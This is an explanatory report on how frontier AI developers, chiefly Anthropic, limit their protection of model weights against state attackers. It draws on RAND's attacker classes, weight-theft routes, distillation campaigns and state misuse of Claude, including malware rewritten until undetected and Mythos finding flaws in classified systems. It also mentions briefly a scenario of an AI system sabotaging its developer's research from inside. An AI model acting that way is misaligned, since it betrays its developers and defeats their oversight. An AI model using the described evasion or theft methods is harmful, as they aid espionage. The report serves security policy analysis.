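# Why AI developers say defending against state attackers is beyond their responsibility

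## What would it take to stop a state from stealing an AI model?

Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of them publish policies for protecting those models from theft. The policies promise protection against criminals, activists and corporate spies, but most don't promise to keep out a government that targets the company specifically. Developers and their defenders justify this limit by arguing that states gain little from today's models, that no company can stop a top intelligence service, that trying would take too much money and research time, that a company acting alone would fall behind, and that only governments have the means. The strength of these arguments depends largely on what capabilities a government can use to break in and on what exactly it would steal.

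### Model weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers. The developer starts with a network of simple calculations whose settings are more or less random, feeds it huge quantities of text and other data, and adjusts the settings step by step until the output improves. The final settings, called the model weights, hold most of what the developer paid for in training. Anyone who can read the file freely can copy it, and copying leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

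Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. For running a finished model, it used an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. To run stolen weights, a thief needs chips and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights themselves.

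A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it loses these controls over a stolen copy. As Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a thief can remove the model's safety limits with a little retraining. The developer also cannot undo the theft. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its day leaked permanently.

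A thief who steals a model's weights does not gain the ability to make the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up, distinguishes the value of stolen weights from that of stolen know-how. Weights can be used immediately, without further research, but they are only one version of one model. Know-how carries over to every later model, provided that the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. The two overlap somewhat, since weights reveal some of the methods used to make them. Still, a stolen model becomes outdated as the developer trains better versions, and a government would need its own data centres and skilled staff to run thousands of copies at once.

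Size is the one property of weights that helps the defender. The files run to terabytes, so if a developer caps how fast data can leave the machines that hold them, copying takes long enough to notice. At one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days.

### Five attackers, five levels

RAND interviewed more than thirty specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and with their help sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, for developers able to defend against it.

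| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hacker looking for easy openings | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, industrial spies; also insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
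| OC4 | Leading state service, routine operation | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top state service, top-priority operation | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The classes describe operations and only loosely the organisations behind them, so one intelligence service can appear in both of the last two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only their few highest-priority operations. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. The budgets also leave out what a state attacker already has: legal cover, access to communications networks, and infrastructure that took decades to build.

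RAND puts a disgruntled senior researcher with no budget in the same category, OC3, as a ten-person criminal gang, because it judged that defending against either takes about the same investment.

Each security level builds on the one before. A company reaches SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and sensible passwords. At SL2 it keeps the weights only on servers, encrypts them, and pays outsiders to test its defences. At SL3 it assumes that someone hostile is already inside, so fewer people may touch the weights, and only through software designed to make copying hard. At SL4 it stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, so a physical device, rather than a program, limits how much data can leave. At SL5 it keeps all weights except those in live use on a network with no outside connection, accepts hardware and software only from in-house teams or extremely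 reliable suppliers, and must match the protection given to top-secret intelligence material. Staff may not plug in an outside device, even for urgent repairs.

RAND's requirements increase with each security level. For example, it asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND's confidence falls as the security levels rise. It defines SL3 as a system that "can likely thwart" its attackers and SL4 as one that can likely thwart most routine state operations. For SL5, it says only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations (OC5). The specialists largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against every attacker, while others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

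RAND meant the levels to help calibrate plans, not as a standard, but others are now turning them into one. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with security staff from AI companies, published a first draft for the top level in March 2026. A July 2026 workshop agenda from the US standards agency, NIST (2026), lists talks on both an SL3 standard and the SL5 draft.

### Thirty-eight ways in

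RAND also catalogued 38 ways someone might get at the weights, in nine groups. Fifteen belong to four groups that most people would recognise as hacking: running unauthorised code, using other people's credentials, breaking the system that controls access, and finding a way around it. Five are specific to AI, including distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the old one's answers without ever accessing the weights. Three involve information that is hard to reach, such as data on disconnected networks or the faint electrical and acoustic signals that computers give off. Seven are physical, ranging from tampering with a device to a military takeover. Of the rest, three go through suppliers and five through people.

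For each route, the specialists estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed. These are some of the results:

| Route | Criminals or insiders (OC3) | Routine state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking an employee | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Compromising equipment or services the company uses | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Bribing or extorting an employee | 60–80% | 60–80% | Over 80% |
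| Getting a planted candidate hired | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Getting past a building's access controls | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Reaching a disconnected network | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |
| Reading leaked signals | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

Across the full list, nine routes have an estimated chance of success above 80% for a routine state operation, and twenty do for a top-priority one. These figures are less alarming than they look, because they assume the target is an average technology company at SL1, apart from the specific defence each route is meant to defeat, and they count one useful step towards the weights as "success", not the theft itself. The estimates are also pooled opinions, which varied far more for states than for criminals.

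RAND thinks the true picture is probably worse, because many of the national security specialists it interviewed said that the great majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Any count of publicly known cases will therefore be too low. The scores also assume a foreign government working in secret, and a developer would have a much harder time keeping the weights from its own government.

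### One target, two operations

A hypothetical developer has a thousand employees, two data centres and one model that a foreign government wants. Its security is good by commercial standards. Staff log in with hardware keys, guards watch the data centres, and only a few people can access the model's weights.

In a routine operation, the foreign service assigns about a hundred people to the job for a year. It is running a hundred other operations and reuses much of what it built for them. Its staff write convincing messages to employees. They look for a forgotten copy of the weights, perhaps a half-trained version on a research machine. They also try suppliers with weaker defences; RAND notes that the thieves who stole customer data from the American retailer Target got in through a heating and ventilation contractor. They probably also have some zero-days, which are software flaws the maker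 doesn't yet know about. But each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, and the same flaw might give the service access to twenty other targets. If the company is hard enough to rob, the service has reason to spend its effort elsewhere. SL4 should let a defender stop this kind of operation most of the time.

If the head of that government decides that the model matters more than almost anything else the service could steal, being harder to rob than other companies no longer helps the company. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) sketches such a campaign. Hackers work on the digital defences while case officers recruit agents at every level of the company. Another team looks for ways to tamper with the company's hardware, specialists study the data centre's power use and electromagnetic emissions, and planners keep a physical break-in in reserve. These efforts run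 for years and support one another. For example, a recruited technician can tell the hackers which machine to target.

The hackers in such an operation can build a novel attack chain, a sequence of steps designed for this one company that often uses several zero-days. Each step gets them only a little further, and because the sequence is new, software that looks for known attacks can recognise little of it. RAND cites an operation that combined four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, itself a security company. According to RAND, monitoring software and a few layers of defence that may stop an attacker with two zero-days may fail against one with fifty.

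An employee with legitimate access can steal a model without breaking in. An intelligence service can bribe or threaten such an employee, or get its own agent hired. Planting an agent is what most clearly separates the two kinds of state operation from crime, because few criminal groups can fund someone to work as a good engineer for two years. The usual defence is to arrange the work so that nobody can steal the model alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the Task Force's draft, requires two people to authorise critical operations on the most sensitive models and does not let anyone stay alone in the rooms that house them.

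An attacker can compromise hardware before a company switches it on, either by altering a component between the factory and the data centre or by arranging for the maker to build in a weakness. The classic case, which RAND lists, is Crypto AG. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned this maker of encryption machines and weakened its products. Buyers can rarely solve this problem by inspecting the hardware. The draft standard therefore calls for encrypted links between sites to pass through two devices from different suppliers, so that a spy who has corrupted one of them still cannot read the traffic.

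Even disconnecting a network from the internet does not fully protect it. One specialist told RAND that secret and top-secret government networks, which should have no contact with the internet, are accidentally connected to it about 300 times a year. Attackers on a routine operation would need luck to exploit such a lapse, but a top-priority operation can have people waiting for one.

### What "defending against states" can mean

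A promise to defend against states might therefore mean SL4 or SL5. Both are demanding, and in *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, the Task Force's co-lead, Thiergart (2025), estimated that most frontier developers had reached neither. But reaching SL4 depends mostly on how much expense and inconvenience a company will accept. Thiergart argued that SL5, unlike the levels below it, has to be built by industry and government together. RAND described SL5 in 2024 as "currently not possible", though RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* has since qualified that judgment for sites that only run finished models under tight restrictions. The Task Force hopes to make SL5 available to developers by 2028 or 2029, and its first draft deals mainly with buildings, chips and other things that a company has to order years ahead.

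Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, told AI Frontiers that SL5 becomes necessary only when it is critical to keep out top-priority state operations. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a developer close to automating AI research. Before that point, a company may face only routine state operations, but it cannot be certain, because foreign governments do not announce their priorities.

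Much of the public argument conflates OC5 operations with those that a leading cyber power can run more than a hundred times a year. The claim that "no company can stop a determined state" has serious support when applied to OC5, but it does not excuse a developer from trying to stop the more frequent operations.

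## What have developers said they will not defend against, and why?

Anthropic has published the most explicit list of attackers it does not promise to stop. It widened the list in May 2025 but has otherwise changed it little since 2024, while its stated reasons for the list have changed a good deal. Other large developers have given some of the same reasons.

### Where Anthropic drew the line

Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, as a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Once a model reached a dangerous enough capability, such as helping a science graduate make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of protections, which it calls an AI Safety Level (ASL). These levels have no fixed relation to RAND's SL1 to SL5, despite the similar names. ASL-2, the baseline, requires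 security that can probably stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 requires strong protection against "most attackers" who try to steal a model's weights.

In October 2024, Anthropic clarified in version 2.0 of the policy which attackers are in scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes in that scope politically motivated hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques". It excludes state-sponsored programmes that "specifically target us", for example with a novel attack chain or by compromising an insider. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build novel attack chains using zero-day vulnerabilities.

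Under this wording, scope depends on whether the attacker has singled out Anthropic. A foreign intelligence service that sends the same booby-trapped email to thousands of companies is in scope, unless it studies Anthropic and designs an attack for it. The exclusion is therefore wider than RAND's top class, OC5, and also covers routine state operations (OC4) aimed at the company.

Anthropic said in version 2.2 that it left out state attackers because further testing should confirm that the model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". It did not mention cost or any difficulty in stopping them.

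When Anthropic moved a model up to ASL-3, it checked that the model had not reached the next set of thresholds. One was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, which Anthropic defined as bringing a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The other was the ability to speed up AI research enough to fit two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. If a model stayed well below both thresholds, Anthropic concluded that ASL-3 was enough. Neither threshold measured what a model could do for a state's hackers or spies. Anthropic kept cyber operations under review separately, with no fixed threshold.

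Anthropic also meant the exclusion to be temporary. In May 2025, its policy required at least ASL-4 security, "which would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", for a model that crossed the AI research threshold, and Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for the weapons threshold too. It had not yet written the ASL-4 standard, but it committed to doing so before training or deploying any such model. It described the policy's safeguards as "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning".

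In a footnote to the same version, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, and so put the world at serious risk. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it lowered the safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Nine months later, Anthropic rebuilt the policy around this argument from competition.

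### The insider footnote

The only substantive change in version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, was to exclude more insiders. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every insider working for a state, and every "sophisticated" insider whether or not a state was involved.

A "sophisticated" insider here is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. A researcher who knows nothing about espionage but can file an access request therefore counts as sophisticated. A basic insider is anyone without such access, so an employee who could request it but hasn't fits both definitions. In effect, Anthropic still promises to defend against employees who would have to break into these systems, but no longer against those who can get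 access legitimately.

Anthropic explained the change in the policy's changelog. The weapons scenarios that worried Anthropic involved large numbers of people getting hold of a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. In the AI research scenarios, the danger was an AI system sabotaging the company's work from inside, which generally requires no theft. Both arguments are about what the model could do in the wrong hands at that stage. The case for not defending against an employee who hands the weights to a foreign government still depends on the original claim that the government would gain little from them.

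Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" in its log of policy changes. It altered only one footnote, but its timing made it matter in practice. No Anthropic model had needed to meet the ASL-3 standard before then. The company first applied the standard later that month, to Claude Opus 4, so it has only ever had to keep the narrower promise about insiders.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with that model, has a blunter list of exclusions. It excludes sophisticated insiders, insiders working for a state, "nation-state attackers", and any group on the level of an "advanced persistent threat" (APT). The security industry uses APT for a skilled group that gets into a network and stays there, usually on behalf of a government. The list no longer requires that the attacker be targeting Anthropic specifically, although "undifferentiated attacks from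 state-sponsored groups" are still in scope. Anthropic's accompanying announcement described the controls as "primarily targeting threats from sophisticated non-state actors".

Anthropic did not commit to its security measures being enough against a state, but it reported more than 100 new controls, several of which would also hinder a state. A second person must approve each request for access to the weights, which also constrains the insiders whom the policy excludes from its scope. Anthropic had also begun to limit how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Over time, it expected this limit to become low enough to make undetected copying very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, which is one of the measures RAND lists for SL5.

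### How state-level protection became a recommendation

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Protection against states had been a requirement for future Anthropic models, but now appears only among the recommendations for all frontier developers.

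| What the model can do | Security required in version 2.2 (May 2025) | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 (February 2026) | Recommendation to the whole industry in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known kinds of weapon | ASL-3 | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Help expert teams or state programmes make new kinds of weapon | ASL-4 expected | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses of the model | Roughly SL4 |
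| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4, against state-level attackers | "Moonshot" security research; central logging and AI analysis of all critical development work | Roughly SL4, against users backed by "top-tier states" |

The "moonshot" projects are research into unconventional ways of keeping out "the world's best-resourced attackers". Anthropic promised to fund and complete significant projects of this kind, but did not promise they would work. Its separate Frontier Safety Roadmap contains more detailed security goals, which Anthropic describes as public but "not hard commitments".

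In the last row of the table, Anthropic's recommendation doesn't match the security level it suggests. It recommends that developers be able to show that even a team backed by a top-tier state could not cause a catastrophe with stolen weights, and it suggests that this would take security roughly in line with SL4. But RAND intended SL4 to defend against routine state operations and SL5 to defend against top-priority ones. Anthropic's wording is consistent with two explanations: it may have had routine operations in mind, or it may be relying on other safeguards to make up the difference.

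Anthropic's recommendation would base the required level of security on the strongest plausible attackers "not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Parties to such a regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights, so a strong enough agreement between governments could reduce the security a developer needs, even if attackers' skills stayed the same.

Anthropic's main argument for the new structure is what it calls a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses to build stronger defences while the others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The world could end up less safe than if that company had carried on too, so Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to the industry-wide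 measures unilaterally. In the same passage, it acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

In a post published the same day, Anthropic (2026) explained more fully what had gone wrong with the old policy. It had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade other companies and governments to act too by the time its models reached the higher thresholds. The evidence turned out to be unclear, because tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold or only come close. Meanwhile, governments had moved slowly on AI safety and become more interested in competitiveness. That left Anthropic alone with requirements that were "very hard to meet unilaterally", and it warned that some might prove "outright impossible to implement without collective action".

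To show the scale of the problem, Anthropic quoted RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. SL5 is a harder target than the one Anthropic recommends in its new policy, and RAND did not say the same of SL4. It is also unclear what the old policy would have required, because Anthropic never finished writing ASL-4. Anthropic says it could have defined the missing levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided against it because that would have defeated the policy's purpose.

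Anthropic retained some conditional promises. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was under control, along the lines of the industry-wide recommendations, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that all the competitors with such models could make a similar case, it would match or exceed their overall level of protection, again delaying development if necessary. If a single competitor adopted a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make "a significant effort" to catch up, but would not necessarily delay development. Anthropic could therefore become committed again to defending against states, but it would judge for itself whether the conditions held, and it warns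 that it will often lack the information to tell.

Later revisions have kept this structure, and SL4 is still only a recommendation to the industry. According to Anthropic's log, the company launched the moonshot projects in April 2026 and replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, redefines the AI research threshold. A model now crosses it if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in situations the policy does not cover.

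### A new reason for the old exclusion

Version 3 also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks its models pose and the protections in place. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February alongside the new policy. It again excludes states that specifically target the company, the ten or so non-state groups with similar means, and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic now explains the exclusion by saying that defending against these attackers "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved", whereas it previously said they would gain little.

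A company might think both that a theft would do little harm and that it couldn't prevent one, but the two reasons call for different responses. A developer can reasonably wait if states would gain little, provided it keeps checking what its models can do. If the defences aren't good enough yet, the remedy is more investment, and the gap becomes more urgent as models improve. Anthropic wrote "currently" in the February report, so it was describing how far its security programme had got, not claiming that no company could ever go further.

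Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that sophisticated insiders and states with novel zero-day attack chains are still out of scope. Anthropic now adds that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the standard needed to stop them. Anthropic is well placed to judge its own systems, but its claim about competitors is harder to check, although it fits Thiergart's May 2025 estimate that most of them had reached neither SL4 nor SL5.

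Anthropic also expects the task to become harder, for reasons that ai.rud.is sets out:

- There is more to defend, because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in quality.
- Models are improving faster than defences are maturing, so capable attackers are pulling ahead of what a developer can reliably stop.
- Other ways of getting at a model's abilities are closing. Anthropic checks its customers more carefully, plans to keep more data on how they use its strongest models, and has made distillation harder. As using a model without safeguards becomes more expensive by these routes, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

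That last point is in some tension with the reason Anthropic gave in 2025. It means that Anthropic expects the motive for theft to grow, partly because of its own precautions, though it doesn't prove that states in particular now have a great deal to gain.

The ten security controls in the August report are much the same as in February. They include outbound data limits, two-person approval and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten and, as ai.rud.is notes, did not identify which six. Outsiders can therefore learn what kinds of defence Anthropic has but not how complete they are.

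The Financial Times has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both at or just below SL3, which is lower than the levels meant to protect against state attackers. Anthropic objected that the assessors had not had access to its systems, which is a fair reason to be cautious about its exact level. But Anthropic had already published that its security falls short of what is needed against states.

### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

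Most frontier developers now have some policy on protecting weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, counts eleven such policies. Where the other large developers explain the limits of their commitments, they mainly cite cost and competition. In the first two versions of its Frontier Safety Framework (2024 and 2025), Google DeepMind warned that stronger security can slow innovation, and argued that some protections are worth much less to society unless other developers adopt them too. It therefore offered them as recommendations to the industry and said its own adoption might depend on what others did, a year before Anthropic took a similar step. OpenAI, in the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable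 safeguards. Meta, in its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. OpenAI's clause applies to safeguards in general and Meta's to any thief, so neither is specifically about states.

### Who gave which reason

Anthropic does not write in any of these documents that stopping states is somebody else's responsibility. That is mostly how others read them. In version 3, Anthropic comes closer to the opposite view, recommending that "a frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its weights are safe even from people backed by top-tier states, though it declines to promise this on its own. The "not our responsibility" reading has some basis, because Anthropic keeps training and selling models while it waits for competitors and governments to act. But this reading merges three different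 statements: that an attacker is out of scope, that the company has not yet achieved the necessary security, and that it cannot commit to a measure unilaterally.

Cost is the reason that developers and their defenders state least explicitly. Anthropic has written that the cost of ASL-3 is reasonable and that the cost of higher levels may not be, but it has not written that state-level security would be too expensive.

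| Reason | Who gave it, and when | In what words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| States have little to gain | Anthropic, May 2025 | The model "would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm" | Company policy |
| It is impossible | RAND, 2024 | SL5 is "currently not possible" | Outside research, which Anthropic later quoted |
| It is impossible alone | Anthropic, February 2026 | Stronger measures "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action" | Company announcement |
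| It costs too much | Anthropic, February 2026 | ASL-3 came at "reasonable costs", but "this may not remain true" at higher levels | Company announcement |
| It needs more investment | Anthropic, February 2026 | It takes "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved" | Company risk report |
| A company acting alone falls behind | Anthropic, February 2026 | "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" | Company policy |
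| It needs governments | Anthropic, February 2026 | It had hoped to "coordinate with governments worldwide" on safeguards too difficult for one company | Company announcement |
| It needs governments | Thiergart, May 2025 | Industry and government have to build SL5 together (paraphrase) | Outsider's view |

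## Do states gain little from today's models, and can they be told apart from other attackers?

Anthropic's original case for leaving targeted state attacks out of scope assumed that a government would gain little from a stolen model, and that a company can sort attackers into types and promise to stop only some of them. The first assumption was defensible in May 2025, at least for biological weapons, but the models of 2026 have made it hard to defend. The second had problems from the start, and AI is making them worse.

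### The argument from proportionality

The argument compares what a thief could do with a model and what the same thief could do without it. Suppose a model can teach a science graduate to make a known biological weapon. That might enable a small terrorist group to carry out an attack it already wanted to make. A state weapons programme already has experts, laboratories and money, so the same model changes much less. The benefit of a security measure is roughly the reduction in the chance of theft multiplied by the harm the theft would add. Measures against a state attacker cost more, and on this reasoning they prevent less harm.

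Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic made a version of this argument in November 2025, in the comments on Habryka's post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. With models as capable as they were then, his concern was "primarily about individual or small groups of terrorists", and he thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers would contain that threat. He added that this could change for more capable models.

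### Experts, substitutes and distillation

States have their own experts, and some of them already use frontier models without stealing anything. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that a search of 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In one case, a user took about an hour to draft an entire grant application with Claude for work with live orthopoxviruses (the family that includes smallpox) at a state-associated laboratory. The laboratory already had the high-containment facilities, and Claude supplied much of the research plan, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. Anthropic did not conclude from such cases that Claude was bringing a biological attack closer, but it found that state-linked researchers routinely get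 around its access controls, which suggests that they consider the model worth some effort.

A state can also use somebody else's model. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, cited expert estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind the United States, and noted that the Chinese military already used American open-source models. Even Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest hacking model, may have near substitutes. Anthropic restricts access to it because of its cyber abilities, and in June 2026 more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the US government about it. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting software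 flaws but "not uniquely good". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security work. They had a reason to play down how special Anthropic's models were, because they wanted the government to lift restrictions on them.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, is a cheaper route than espionage. On 8 September 2026, the NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, announced a joint advisory on it with the FBI and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. They said it gave the companies restricted capabilities faster and at lower cost, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious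 Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*. They also disputed DeepSeek's training cost figure of $5.6 million, which left out the cost of the distilled data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The extent of the Chinese government's involvement is less clear. CyberScoop summarised the agencies' view as tacit encouragement without direction, while The Next Web quoted the wording "likely with Chinese government awareness". A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on the country's AI development. The advisory is therefore evidence that companies in China can obtain American capabilities without stealing weights, but only indirect evidence of what Chinese intelligence services want.

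Anthropic has published its own counts of the exchanges it attributes to particular companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

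Alibaba's operators added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning before answering. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen models on the results. At its peak, the operation ran nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot and DeepSeek went further and passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, believed they were using a Chinese model when they asked Claude to analyse surveillance footage of a single person.

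These are a company's figures about its competitors, and outsiders can't check them, but they fit the government's account. They partly support the proportionality argument, since a country whose companies can copy so much by querying the models has less need to break into developers' systems. But they also count against it, because companies don't run thousands of fake accounts to get something of little value. Distillation doesn't carry over the original model's safeguards, but Anthropic found in experiments that the process can pass on dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges barely touch on those subjects.

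Distillation is also a poor substitute for theft when the model is not public. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had argued in early 2025, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, that people sometimes overstate the effect. He pointed out that DeepSeek's R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if it had learned partly from one of them, and he expected that some attackers would still need the weights themselves.

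Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly supports this. It saw distillation attempts only against models open to anyone, and none against Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to an older Claude model and a competitor's model instead. The better a developer guards access to its most capable models, the more a state that wants their abilities has to rely on stealing the weights or building its own models.

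### What a state could gain in 2026

The most direct evidence that a state can gain from a frontier model is a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic disrupted. Anthropic linked the operators to the group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operators targeted more than twenty organisations, including government ministries, embassies and companies that make military drones, and used Claude at every stage. Their AI agents tested whether security products detected their malware and, when one did, rewrote and retested the malware until it went undetected.

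Normally, a defender who learns to recognise an attacker's tools forces the attacker to spend time making new ones. Automating that work saves much of the time. The operators already had the expertise of an experienced intelligence service, so they are the kind of attacker that should gain little under the proportionality argument. They also automated the work with models less capable than Mythos or Fable. Anthropic could at least ban their accounts, which it could not do to the users of a stolen copy.

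Reports about Mythos suggest that a stolen model could now help a state considerably more. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner, citing General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. An unnamed US official told Finley (2026), of the Associated Press, that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) likewise describes a test by a red team, which attacks a system with its owner's permission, rather than a breach from outside. The NSA declined to comment.

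The official's version is safer to rely on, since Warner was repeating what someone else had told him. Even that version is striking, because a top intelligence service has a limited number of people who can find serious flaws, so it has to ration its zero-days. A model that finds flaws in hours could give it enough zero-days to use against many more targets. The gain would be smaller if defenders used similar models to repair the flaws first, and smaller still if the 100 experts are right that other models do nearly as well. But their point only makes stealing Mythos in particular less valuable. It doesn't show that a state gains little from such models.

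Western cyber agencies treat that gain as real. In June 2026 the agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand jointly warned that new models were "fundamentally transforming both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", DW reported.

A state could gain far more than a criminal from weaknesses in encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer methods. Both *Feds* and *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) report that the NSA also warned that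 adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to unlock later.

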